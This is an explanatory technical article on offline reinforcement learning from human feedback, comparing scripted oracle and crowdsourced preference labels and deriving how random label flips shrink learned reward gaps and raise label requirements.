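# Crowdsourced and oracle preference labels in offline reinforcement learning from human feedback: how label noise changes policy quality

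## How a policy is trained from a fixed dataset and preference labels

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn more of a numerical reward. The program's rule for choosing actions is its policy. At each step the policy receives the state of its surroundings (for a simulated robot, the angles and speeds of its joints) and returns an action. Training adjusts the policy towards actions that bring more reward over the whole run. Somebody has to write the reward formula, which is often the hard part. In *Uni-RLHF*, a platform and benchmark for learning from human judgements, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) revised the formula for three simulated driving tasks several times before settling on one with eight terms. It grants 20 points for reaching the goal and deducts 40 for a collision and 0.3 for every time step.

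Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the reward formula with people's judgements. In its most common form, an annotator watches two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one. Comparing clips is often easier than demonstrating the task, as *PrefO2O* (2026) notes, because a demonstration has to supply the right action at every moment.

In offline reinforcement learning, a policy learns from a fixed set of recordings and does not act in the environment until training is over. This suits robots, vehicles and other settings where an untrained policy could do damage. Offline RLHF, also called offline preference-based reinforcement learning, uses recordings without rewards and comparisons between pieces of those recordings. The comparisons may come from people, but in much of the research a script computes them from a reward formula that the environment already has.

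### From recordings to a learned reward

*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) gives the standard definition of the problem. Training starts from a static dataset of trajectories, each an unbroken run of states, actions and next states. The dataset holds no rewards, and nobody may run the environment during training. The trajectories need not show competent performance of the task, and may come from random actions, a mixture of policies or demonstrations of something else. In one of the paper's examples, the dataset contains only trips between random points on a grid, and the annotator wants the robot to circle the grid anticlockwise. No trajectory shows a full circle, but the trained policy circles the grid because the labels favoured segments that went anticlockwise.

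The next step is to cut short segments of equal length from the trajectories and pair them. Because the segments are already recorded, the annotator only has to watch a replay. The pairing is usually random. Yuan and colleagues also tried choosing the pairs on which the predictions of several preliminary reward models differed most. With 100 crowd labels per task, this gave better policies than random pairing on both tasks they tested, though with only three training runs each.

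Each pair then receives a preference label. Yuan and colleagues write it as two numbers that sum to one:

- (1, 0) if the first segment is better
- (0, 1) if the second is better
- (0.5, 0.5) if they are equal

Preference labels are scarce compared with recorded steps. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes 2,000 labeled pairs as standard for benchmarks in this field, while a typical dataset has a million steps.

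To get from a few thousand comparisons to a score for every step, researchers train a reward model. This is a neural network that takes one state and one action and returns a number, r(s, a). In Yuan and colleagues' basic version it has three layers of 256 units, with a final function that keeps every score between −1 and 1, and they use an ensemble of three such networks for stability. What connects the network to the labels is the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about choice that dates from 1952. Write R⁰ and R¹ for the sums of the scores over the first and second segment. The model then sets the probability that an annotator prefers the first segment at

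$$P(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1) = \frac{e^{R^0}}{e^{R^0} + e^{R^1}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R^0 - R^1)}}$$

The probability of each choice depends only on the difference between the two reward sums. If the sums are equal, the annotator is equally likely to choose either option, and as the difference grows, the choice of the option with the higher sum becomes nearly certain. The model therefore allows for some inconsistent choices on close pairs but assumes that a wrong choice is very unlikely when the difference is large. Adding the same constant to the reward at every step raises both sums equally, so the labels cannot be used to determine that constant.

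Training adjusts the network to make the observed labels probable. The quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all labelled pairs, where y(0) and y(1) are the two numbers in the label:

$$L = -\big[\,y(0)\,\log P(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1) + y(1)\,\log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0)\,\big]$$

If the network currently gives the two segments in a pair sums of 3 and 2, the difference is 1, so the probability of preferring the first segment is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. With the label (1, 0), the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31, and training will widen the gap a little further. With (0, 1), the loss would be 1.31. With (0.5, 0.5), the loss is the average of the two, 0.81, and it falls to its minimum of 0.69 when the sums become equal, so training on a tie brings the two sums closer together. In Yang and colleagues' account of the standard method, however, the loss has no term for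 ties, so a tied pair has no effect on the network's training.

The trained reward network scores every step in the dataset, including the large majority that no annotator saw. Annotators judge whole clips, so the network has to infer which steps account for each judgment. Once scored, the dataset is like any other offline dataset with rewards. Because reward learning and policy training are separate stages, any offline algorithm can then train the policy.

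### Training a policy without trying anything out

Most offline algorithms estimate a Q-value, written Q(s, a), which is the total future reward expected after taking action a in state s. The target for Q(s, a) is the reward for the current step plus a discounted estimate of the best Q-value available in the next state. The best Q-value is taken over all possible actions, including many that never appear in the dataset, whose values the network can only extrapolate. Suppose ten unseen actions are each truly worth 5 and their estimates scatter around 5. The largest estimate will almost always exceed 5, and that excess passes back into the values of earlier states.

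In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy corrects an overestimate of an action's value by trying the action and observing the result, as Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Offline, the policy can't try the action, so the overestimate remains. Without a safeguard, the policy drifts towards actions that seem good only because the dataset has no record of them. Three algorithms that guard against this recur throughout the experiments on preference labels.

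*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduces implicit Q-learning (IQL), which never evaluates actions outside the dataset. It estimates a state's value with an expectile, an average that gives more weight to the better recorded actions. If half the recorded actions in a state are worth 0 and half are worth 10, the plain average is 5. With the expectile parameter at 0.7 the estimate is 7, and at 0.9 it is 9, so raising the parameter moves the estimate toward the value of the best recorded action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes 0.7 as a balance between exploiting the best recorded actions and being misled by noise in a finite sample. After estimating these values, IQL trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, with far more weight on those whose value exceeds the state's estimated value.

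Conservative Q-learning (CQL), from Kumar and colleagues, lets the algorithm evaluate actions that are not in the dataset but makes those estimates pessimistic. It adds a penalty to the training objective that pushes Q-values down for actions the current policy is likely to choose and up for actions in the dataset. The policy therefore favours an unrecorded action only if its Q-value stays high despite the penalty. With a large enough penalty, the policy's estimated value is a lower bound on its true value.

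TD3+BC (Fujimoto and Gu, 2021) takes the simplest approach, constraining the policy through its own objective. One term rewards actions with a high Q-value, and the other keeps the policy close to the actions in the dataset. Kostrikov and colleagues describe the second as a supervised-learning term, of the kind used for plain imitation ("BC" stands for behaviour cloning).

### Methods that skip the reward model

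Some methods train a policy directly from preference labels, without first learning a reward model. Yang and colleagues list several for control tasks, including contrastive preference learning, which trains the policy to make the actions in preferred segments more likely relative to those in rejected ones. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) uses this method with labels from an AI model instead of a human annotator. Researchers use such methods partly because they distrust reward models trained on few labels. On two simulated walking tasks, Yang and colleagues plotted Bradley-Terry rewards against the true rewards and found that the learned values clustered in the middle of the range and lost much of the true rewards' structure.

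The best-known direct method belongs to language models. In direct preference optimisation (DPO) the two "segments" are two answers to the same prompt x, a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected one y₋. The loss for one pair is

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_+|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_+|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_-|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_-|x)}\right]\right)$$

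Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy from before training, and β controls how strongly departures from that copy count. The DPO loss is the same Bradley-Terry loss, with the reward replaced by a ratio that measures how much more likely the answer has become since training began. A wrong label in DPO affects the policy directly because no reward model averages it against other labels first, though gradient steps on other pairs can still outweigh it.

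### The tasks and the score

Comparing label sources requires common tasks, and most comparisons use D4RL, a collection of offline datasets and simulators (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020). Three groups of its tasks matter most here.

In the locomotion tasks, a simulated body has to run. The body is a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker or a flat, cheetah-like runner called HalfCheetah. Each environment comes with a hand-written reward, called the task reward, which according to *MOORL* (2025) rewards forward speed at every step and subtracts a penalty for large control inputs. The datasets differ in the skill of the policies that produced them. For "medium", Fu and colleagues stopped a policy's training early and recorded a million steps of its behaviour. "Medium-replay" contains everything the policy did while training to that level, and "medium-expert" combines equal parts of medium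 and expert recordings.

AntMaze puts a four-legged robot in a maze, with a task reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The recordings mostly lead to other places, so the policy has to combine parts of different ones. For example, one recording may go from A to B and another from B to C, while the policy is tested on going from A to C. Adroit is a simulated hand with 24 joints that twirls a pen, opens a door, hammers a nail or moves a ball. Its "human" datasets hold only 25 demonstrations per task. The "expert" datasets come from a fully trained policy, and the "cloned" ones are half demonstrations and half output from a policy that imitates them.

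Raw returns differ hugely between these tasks, so papers report a normalised score:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{policy's return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}$$

Returns are normalized so that a random policy scores 0 and a reference expert scores 100. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the HalfCheetah reference returns as −280.18 for the random policy and 12,135 for the expert. A policy with a return of 5,000 therefore scores 100 × 5,280.18 / 12,415.18, or 42.5. Good policies score above 110 on some datasets. The meaning of 100 depends on the benchmark. In locomotion, it is the return of a policy trained with a strong online algorithm, and in Adroit, it is the return of one that learned from human demonstrations and then improved by practice. In AntMaze, it is the maximum possible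 return, so the score is the percentage of attempts that reach the goal.

Studies of preference labels usually also report a task-reward baseline, which is a policy trained with the same offline algorithm on the same dataset, but using the task reward. The performance gap between that baseline and a policy trained on preference labels shows how much was lost, or occasionally gained, by using the labels instead of the task reward.

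### Why most labels come from a script

The simulators in D4RL provide a task reward, which makes it easy to generate preference labels without people. A script sums the reward over each of two segments and marks the segment with the larger sum as preferred. These oracle labels cost almost nothing, and a script can produce as many as needed. Other laboratories can also reproduce them exactly, so differences between annotators don't affect comparisons of algorithms. Yuan and colleagues observe that earlier benchmarks for comparison labels all relied on such scripts. In their 2026 experiments, Yang and colleagues still used scripted labels for all 16 of their locomotion and navigation tasks, and human labels for three robot-manipulation datasets.

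Oracle labels are good for testing whether an algorithm can recover a reward from comparisons. They are weaker evidence of how it will perform when people make the comparisons, because a person watching a clip cannot see the task reward or add it up. These people are often not specialists. Yuan and colleagues paid about 100 annotators, none of whom had worked in reinforcement learning or robotics, and gave them written instructions and five worked examples per task. Labels from annotators like these are crowd labels. Expert labels, a third source, come from researchers or trained annotators.

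A crowd label can contradict the task reward because the annotator misread the clip, because the two segments were almost equally good, or because the annotator cared about something the reward formula leaves out, such as whether the robot's gait looked natural. The word "noise" often covers all three, though only the first is clearly a mistake.

The final score measures the task reward, which also produced the oracle labels but which the crowd annotators never saw. Yuan and colleagues list this mismatch among the open problems of their benchmark. It makes a low score for a crowd-trained policy harder to interpret, because the labels may have been wrong or the policy may have learned to do something else that people preferred.

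On the D4RL locomotion tasks, Yuan and colleagues found that IQL produced policies of almost the same quality from crowdsourced labels as from oracle labels, while TD3+BC showed a large difference. The effect of crowdsourced labels on policy quality therefore depends partly on the offline RL algorithm.

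## How oracle and crowd labels are made, and why they differ

Oracle and crowd labels take the same form and go into the same loss function, but they are based on different information. A script computes each oracle label using only the task reward at every step of both segments, while a crowd worker chooses a label using two short videos and a page of instructions.

### Labels from summed reward

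The usual rule for an oracle label fits on one line. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from preferences, write it as

$$y = \begin{cases}(1,0) & \text{if } \sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t^0,a_t^0) > \sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t^1,a_t^1)\\ (0,1) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where H is the number of steps in each segment.

The rule ignores the size of the gap, so a segment that wins by 0.01 gets the same label as one that wins by 300. It also produces almost no ties on the locomotion tasks, because the rewards there have many decimal places and two sums over 200 steps almost never match exactly.

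Sparse rewards can produce ties between segments. In AntMaze, the rewards in any segment that stops short of the goal sum to 0. Taken literally, the rule labels a pair of such segments (0, 1), which marks whichever one comes second as preferred. A script can return (0.5, 0.5) instead, but that label doesn't show which robot was closer to the goal.

A less obvious drawback of perfectly consistent labels is that they don't show how much better one outcome is than another. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) illustrate this with a gamble in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. A risky action wins some amount half the time and loses 10 the other half, while a safe action always gives 0. If the win is worth 11, the risky action averages +0.5 and is the better choice. If the win is worth 9, it averages −0.5 and the safe action is better. An error-free script ranks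 winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so no number of its labels can determine which action the policy should take. If an annotator erred more often on close pairs, the error rates would reveal the sizes of the gaps, so some kinds of inconsistency carry information that a perfect oracle's labels lack.

### Ranking by regret

Summed reward also leaves out where a segment starts and ends. Knox and colleagues describe two hypothetical clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is heading for the wall, but the clip stops before the crash. In the second, the car avoids a crash but scrapes the wall. The scrape lowers the second clip's reward, while the crash comes too late to lower the first's, so the summed-reward rule labels the first clip as preferred.

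Their alternative is to rank segments by regret, which measures how far the actions fell short of the best ones available. Write V\*(s) for the most future reward that any policy could expect from state s, and Q\*(s, a) for the same quantity when the next action has to be a. Then

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

and the segment with the lower regret is the better one. If the environment has no randomness, the intermediate values cancel and the regret is V\*(start) − (summed reward + V\*(end)).

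*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives a pair of segments that get different labels under summed reward and regret. Each step has a reward of −1, and both segments last two steps, so both sum to −2. One robot walks towards the goal and the other walks away. Suppose the goal is five steps away at the start, which makes V\*(start) equal to −5. The first robot ends three steps away and has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps away and has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Labelling by summed reward gives a tie, while labelling by regret favours the robot that walks towards the goal.

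A script can read the task reward directly but has to estimate V\* and Q\*. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) did this in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* for simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a drawer. They first trained a policy with soft actor-critic, a standard online algorithm, until it succeeded on every attempt. They then used the trained model as a critic to label pairs of 64-step segments by estimated regret. For one task they plotted 5,000 recorded steps and found that the task reward arrived mostly on completion, while regret was spread much more evenly over the attempt. Labels based on regret can therefore rank two segments from early in an attempt, where summed reward would provide little basis for ranking them.

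However, errors in the critic become errors in the labels. Cho and colleagues followed an earlier labelling procedure but did not retrain the critic on all the recorded data, and they warn that their labels may be noisier as a result. The method also requires somebody to solve the task before labelling, which limits it to benchmarks. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) applies the same idea to single actions. Its script compares two actions in the same state by their advantage, Q\* − V\*, and samples the label with Bradley-Terry probabilities.

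The term "synthetic label" can refer to a label that a script computes from regret or one that it computes from summed reward. The two kinds of script sometimes give conflicting labels to the same pair, even though no human is involved.

### Scripted teachers with built-in faults

Lee and colleagues thought it unrealistic to test algorithms only on perfect labels, and built a set of scripted annotators, which they call teachers, with adjustable faults. Their script handles a pair in four steps:

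1. If even the better segment sums to less than a skip threshold, it discards the pair.
2. If the two sums differ by less than an equality threshold, it returns (0.5, 0.5).
3. Otherwise it draws a winner at random, using the formula below.
4. It reverses the result with probability ε, the flip rate.

The formula for the third step is a Bradley-Terry model with two extra controls:

$$P(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\sum_{t}\gamma^{H-t}\,r(s_t^0,a_t^0)\big)}{\exp\big(\beta\sum_{t}\gamma^{H-t}\,r(s_t^0,a_t^0)\big)+\exp\big(\beta\sum_{t}\gamma^{H-t}\,r(s_t^1,a_t^1)\big)}$$

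The constant β sets how reliably the teacher prefers the better segment. At β = 0 the teacher chooses at random, and as β approaches infinity its choices approach those of a perfect oracle. When the constant γ is below 1, the teacher is short-sighted and gives the last steps of a segment more weight than the first. Each teacher in the benchmark differs from the perfect oracle in only one setting.

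| Teacher | Changed setting | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | none | an error-free judge of summed reward |
| Stochastic | β = 1 | hesitation between segments of similar value |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | accidental wrong answers |
| Skip | skip threshold above 0 | refusal to compare two bad segments |
| Equal | equality threshold above 0 | calling near-equal segments a tie |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | remembering mainly the end of the clip |

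The stochastic and mistake teachers both produce wrong labels, but on different pairs. When two segments' reward sums differ by 0.1, the stochastic teacher picks the worse segment 47.5% of the time and the mistake teacher 10% of the time. When the sums differ by 5, the stochastic teacher is wrong less than 1% of the time, while the mistake teacher is still wrong 10% of the time. Errors on such clear pairs distort the learned reward more, because they are nearly impossible under the Bradley-Terry model.

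The stochastic teacher's noise also depends on the units of the reward. On a task where the two sums typically differ by 50, a teacher with β = 1 almost always prefers the segment with the higher sum, as an oracle would. The short-sighted setting gives little weight to most of a long clip. With γ = 0.9, the last 22 steps of a 200-step segment carry 90% of the weight.

Lee and colleagues tested the teachers on policies trained online, which collect new behaviour during training. Two leading algorithms performed fairly well with correct labels but often badly with the stochastic and mistake teachers. On a hard four-legged walking task, the teachers that declared ties or skipped pairs gave better results than the perfect oracle, possibly because forcing a winner on a near-equal pair does more harm than good, even when the winner is technically correct.

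*RIME* (2024), a method for learning from noisy preferences, uses the same definitions for its mistake, skip, equal and short-sighted teachers. Lee and colleagues caution that no single teacher may match how real people behave, and suggest combining several faults. But even a combination would start from the task reward, so the teachers can imitate a worker who makes mistakes, hesitates or forgets the start of the clip, but not one who judges by something the reward formula leaves out.

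### How Uni-RLHF collected its crowd labels

Yuan and colleagues tried to reproduce the real-world conditions of cheap, non-expert annotation. They used about 100 workers who were new to the field, aged 18 to 45 and from many professions. For each pair, a worker watched two clips and judged which was more helpful for achieving the robot's goal, answering left, right or equal. The instructions gave workers no way to skip a pair when both clips were bad, which B-Pref's skip teacher can do.

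Each clip lasted four seconds on the locomotion and AntMaze tasks (200 steps at 50 frames per second) and a little over three seconds on the robot-hand tasks (50 steps at 15 frames per second). The team gathered 2,000 labelled pairs for each of these tasks.

Workers did not have to invent a standard of their own. The written rules and the worked examples set one for each task, and the rules differ a good deal:

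- In the locomotion tasks, a robot that moves normally beats one that is falling or unstable, and distance decides between two robots that both move normally.
- In AntMaze, a robot walking towards the target beats one that has fallen, stopped or turned the wrong way. If both walk normally, the closer one wins.
- In the hammer task, the deeper nail wins, and a smoother action breaks a tie.
- In three of the five Atari games, Breakout, Enduro and Qbert, the clip with the higher score wins. Yuan and colleagues also asked workers to play each game for at least ten minutes first.

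On those three games, the rule for workers is close to the task reward, so most contradictions there should be errors. In AntMaze, the workers had more information than the scripted oracle. When neither robot reaches the goal, the summed rewards tie, but a worker who follows the rules picks the robot that is closer. Such crowd labels add preferences where the oracle has none, rather than contradicting it.

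The researchers checked label quality in two ways during collection. They mixed in a small set of pairs that experts had already labelled, and discarded crowd labels that fell below an accuracy threshold. They also reviewed labels as they arrived and rewrote the task descriptions where workers had misunderstood them. They say both measures bring "the intent of crowdsourcing" into line with that of the experts.

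### What the 98% figure measures

Yuan and colleagues tested whether the examples and the filter helped, using one of their driving tasks, in which a simulated car has to turn left at a crossing and merge into a particular lane. Experts first annotated 300 trajectory segments. In each of five crowdsourcing runs, crowdworkers then annotated 100 trajectories under three conditions: with the task description only, with the five worked examples added, and with the filter added as well. Agreement with the experts rose at each stage and reached 98%.

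The 98% measures agreement with annotations by the experts who wrote the rules, and the task reward was not used. The figure is easy to misread, partly because Yuan and colleagues call those annotations "oracle" in this test.

Two features of the test also make high agreement likely. The filter removes labels that disagree with expert judgement, which itself accounts for some of the last improvement. The left-turn rules are also close to a checklist. A car that finishes beats one that doesn't, and a car that stays on the road without crashing beats one that fails to. If neither rule decides the comparison, the faster car wins, with a tie allowed if the average speeds differ by less than 0.2 metres per second. Two people can apply these rules and rarely disagree. Deciding whether a walking robot looks "abnormal" is more subjective, and Yuan and colleagues report no such agreement test for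 the locomotion tasks.

Crowd labels that matched the experts' perfectly could still contradict the task reward. Suppose two cars each drive for five seconds without crashing or finishing. The first covers two metres more, so its average speed is 0.4 metres per second higher and it wins under the written rules. But it also changes lanes three times, while the second car stays in its lane. The task reward for this environment adds a point per metre and deducts one per lane change. If the cars earn the same on everything else, the first car's total reward is one point lower, so an oracle picks the second.

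### Why a worker and a script disagree

The simplest cause is that a worker misreads a clip or clicks the wrong button. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) reports mistake rates of 5% to 10% among its human annotators and treats the mistakes as random labelling errors. That range is the main empirical support for using a flip rate of about 0.1 in simulations, but it comes from video games, where the score gives a fairly clear standard of what counts as better.

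Groups of workers add errors that no individual makes. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early demonstration of the method on Atari games, found that on most games, human labels worked about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse. It offers three possible reasons: labelling errors, inconsistency between contractors who labelled the same training run, and an uneven pace of labelling, which bunched the labels in a few parts of the game. Bunching reduces coverage even if every label is correct. Inconsistency between workers could affect Uni-RLHF too. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), which proposes a way to learn a reward from fewer comparisons, reused Uni-RLHF's crowd labels and suggests that they may contain several patterns of preference.

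When two segments have nearly equal rewards, oracle and crowd labels can disagree without anybody making a mistake in the usual sense. Suppose two walkers earn total rewards of 600.0 and 600.4 over their four-second clips. The oracle labels the second one better. No viewer could see the difference, so a worker will either answer "equal" or choose on some small impression, and workers who choose will contradict the oracle about half the time. These contradictions matter little, since the two segments are nearly as good as each other under the task reward.

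Sometimes the video lacks the information needed to decide which behaviour is better. For example, the locomotion tasks penalise large control inputs (the forces the policy applies at the joints), which a viewer cannot see. Uni-RLHF's instructions tell workers that the robot should minimise energy use, but never explain how to judge this from a video. Context can be missing too. The 2017 Atari experiments failed to get past the first level of Qbert with human labels, and the paper's tentative explanation is that short clips of the game are confusing and hard to evaluate.

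Workers may also give more weight to a decisive moment than to a clip's total reward. Some of Uni-RLHF's rules require this. In the pen task, a hand has to turn a pen to match a target, and a clip that ends with the pen aligned beats one where the hand is still adjusting. A reward for closeness at every step could reverse that ranking if the second pen stayed fairly close throughout and the first aligned only at the end. Yuan and colleagues suspect that this is a strength of human labelers. They describe scripted labels as short-sighted and propose that humans judge a clip as a whole.

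The remaining cause is that workers correctly apply a different standard from the task reward. For example, under Uni-RLHF's instructions for Walker2d, the two-legged walker, workers should prefer a robot that walks normally to one that is about to fall or is walking abnormally, such as on one leg, even if the other robot travels further.

This example compares two 200-step segments with made-up but plausible rewards. Robot A hops on one leg and earns 4.0 per step for forward motion, minus 0.1 for effort. Robot B walks normally but more slowly, and earns 3.0 per step for forward motion, minus 0.05 for effort.

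| | Robot A (one leg) | Robot B (normal gait) |
|---|---|---|
| Summed task reward | 200 × 3.9 = 780 | 200 × 2.95 = 590 |
| Oracle label | better | worse |
| Label under the written rules | worse | better |

The worker who picks robot B has watched carefully and followed the instructions, and the oracle has applied its rule correctly. The gap of 190 is so large that the worker's answer would be almost impossible under the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1.

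Quality control makes such contradictions more common. If this pair were in the expert validation set, the filter would penalize a worker for agreeing with the oracle. The rules for the hopper and the HalfCheetah also rank stable, normal movement above distance, so the same conflict can arise in all nine locomotion datasets. Some of the difference between crowd and oracle labels therefore comes from the instructions.

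These causes call for different remedies. Taking the majority of three workers' labels removes many slips, but it would only confirm the verdict on robot B. Longer clips might help with Qbert but do nothing for invisible joint forces. A contradiction rate counts all of these cases together, so on its own it is a poor measure of how many labels are wrong.

### Do people judge by summed reward?

On Walker2d, crowd workers and the scripted oracle use different criteria for good behavior. Knox and colleagues tested whether people's preferences differ from a ranking by summed reward even when they know the reward formula and have good reason to accept it.

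The researchers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and taught them a game in which a delivery van moves over a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 and hitting a sheep costs 50, and either event ends the game. An ordinary road square costs 1 and a brick one costs 2. A coin adds 1, and a roadblock costs another 1. The researchers presented these amounts as dollars and told participants to aim for the most money. Participants practiced driving the van on a series of maps before giving any preferences.

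Knox and colleagues had each participant compare 40 to 50 pairs of short routes. Participants could also answer "same" or "can't tell". The researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers and removed people who scored badly on a comprehension test or who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. That left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

The researchers could calculate the summed reward and the regret of every route exactly, so they compared how well each quantity predicted the answers. They measured this by cross-entropy loss on preferences not used for fitting, where lower is better.

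| Assumption about how people choose | Test loss |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 |
| Summed reward | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

Regret predicted the answers better than summed reward did. In a second analysis, which held the difference in summed reward fixed, people tended to prefer routes that improved the van's prospects between start and end. The rank correlation was at least 0.3, and the summed-reward rule can't explain this effect.

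The regret model predicted people's choices modestly better than summed reward did. Its loss of 0.57 means that it gave the answer people chose a typical probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for summed reward and 50% for a coin toss. Neither rule explained most of the variation in people's choices. Knox and colleagues had designed the game so that bad moves were easy to spot but the best moves were hard to work out, so participants couldn't have followed the regret rule exactly.

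The choice of rule affected the resulting policies mainly when labels were scarce. Knox and colleagues split the preferences into training sets of different sizes, learned a reward from each set under each rule, and calculated the best policy for that reward. With sets of roughly 18 to 90 preferences, the regret rule led to near-optimal policies more often. With about 180 or more, both rules always did, although regret usually performed slightly better. The test was easy because it used a small grid with a handful of reward terms and no randomness in its dynamics. It was also far from a simulated walker, where nobody can calculate regret exactly and the crowd workers never saw a reward formula. The narrower finding that carries over is that a person can know the task reward, share its aim, and still contradict the summed-reward oracle.

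People's judgements also depend on how researchers ask for them. In a follow-up, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of steering participants towards a chosen rule. One group saw each segment's summed reward or regret while choosing. This is only a proof of concept, because it requires the reward that the labels are meant to reveal. The researchers trained a second group in the rule, and for the third they changed only the wording of the question.

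Showing people the numbers and training them both brought their choices close to the intended rule, whether that was summed reward or regret. Rewording the question had a significant effect only for some rules in some settings. On an unfamiliar task, however, participants trained in one of the rules no longer followed it at all, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the procedure had tired them out. Uni-RLHF's written rules and worked examples resemble this training, but they teach workers to rank gait above distance, whereas Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught a formula derived from the reward.

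## What wrong labels do to the learned reward

Training fits a reward model to labels that don't include the annotators' reasons. A label from an accidental click therefore looks the same in the dataset as one from a considered preference for a normal gait. The two affect the learned reward differently, because accidental clicks occur on all kinds of pairs, while a preference about gait affects the same kind of pair every time.

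### Random flips shrink the reward gaps

Take a pair of segments and let p be the probability that an annotator who makes no slips prefers the first. Each label then flips with probability ε, whatever the clips contain. The dataset can record a preference for the first segment in two ways. Either the annotator preferred it and the label stayed as it was, or the annotator preferred the second segment and the label flipped. Adding the two probabilities gives the observed probability q:

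$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

A model that minimises the standard loss on unlimited flipped labels predicts q instead of p. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves this for language models trained with DPO, and the same holds for a reward model because it uses the same loss.

If p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, then q = 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap between two segments is the log-odds of the preference probability. The true gap is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, and the gap inferred from the noisy labels is ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. The first segment still has the higher inferred reward, but the gap is less than half its true size.

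The order stays the same because q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½), so q − ½ has the same sign as p − ½ whenever ε is below one half. At ε = 0.5, every pair has q = 0.5 and the labels carry no information. At ε = 0.6, the pair above has q = 0.42, so the learned order is reversed.

Wrong labels shrink large reward gaps proportionally more than small ones. If labels are flipped at rate ε, the probability that a label favors the better option can't rise above 1 − ε. A flip rate of 0.2 therefore caps every inferred reward gap at ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39.

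| True gap | p | q at ε = 0.2 | Inferred gap | Share of true gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 59% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 57% |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 48% |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.796 | 1.36 | 27% |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.800 | 1.39 | 14% |

Wrong labels can change which policy looks best if they shrink some rewards by a larger factor than others, although shrinking every reward by the same factor would not. Suppose a safe action always earns 0, while a risky one earns 5 a third of the time and loses 2 otherwise. The risky action averages +0.33, so it is the better choice. Now suppose researchers collect unlimited labels comparing each risky outcome with the safe one, at a flip rate of 0.2. The inferred rewards are 1.36 for the win and −0.99 for the loss, so the risky action appears to average −0.20. A policy that maximizes the learned reward would therefore choose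 the safe action, even though that reward ranks all three outcomes correctly.

Anyone who knows ε can solve the formula for p: (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.9. Some loss functions for language models include this correction.

### The cost in extra labels

Flips also make the order harder to detect. They multiply the distance between q and one half by 1 − 2ε, while the random scatter in an average of n labels falls only as 1/√n. Keeping the same reliability on a close pair therefore takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels.

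| Flip rate | Labels needed, relative to no flips | Clean labels that 2,000 flipped ones are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 times | 1,280 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 times | 720 |
| 0.3 | 6.3 times | 320 |
| 0.4 | 25 times | 80 |

*Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives the same factor for the quality of a trained policy. The proof assumes a loss that corrects for a known flip rate, policies whose log action probabilities are linear in fixed features (up to normalisation), and training data that covers those features well. It gives a sufficient number of labels, which may be more than a particular task needs. With the uncorrected loss, extra labels reduce the scatter but leave the gaps shrunken.

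The factor understates how many labels are needed for pairs that an oracle would never get wrong. One oracle label settles the order of such a pair, but at a flip rate of 0.2, it takes seven labels for the majority to be right at least 95% of the time.

### Why perfect labels fit any gap

With an errorless oracle, p is always 0 or 1, and no finite reward gap produces either value. The loss on a correctly ordered pair keeps falling as the gap widens, from 0.31 at a gap of 1 to 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10, so the fitted gap depends on when training stops and on the range of scores the network can output.

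Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Binary Reward Labeling* that when each step's reward must lie between −1 and 1 and no step occurs twice in the data, the best-fitting reward is +1 for every step of every preferred segment and −1 for every step of every rejected one. For two 200-step segments, the fitted gap in total reward is 400, even if the true difference was 0.01.

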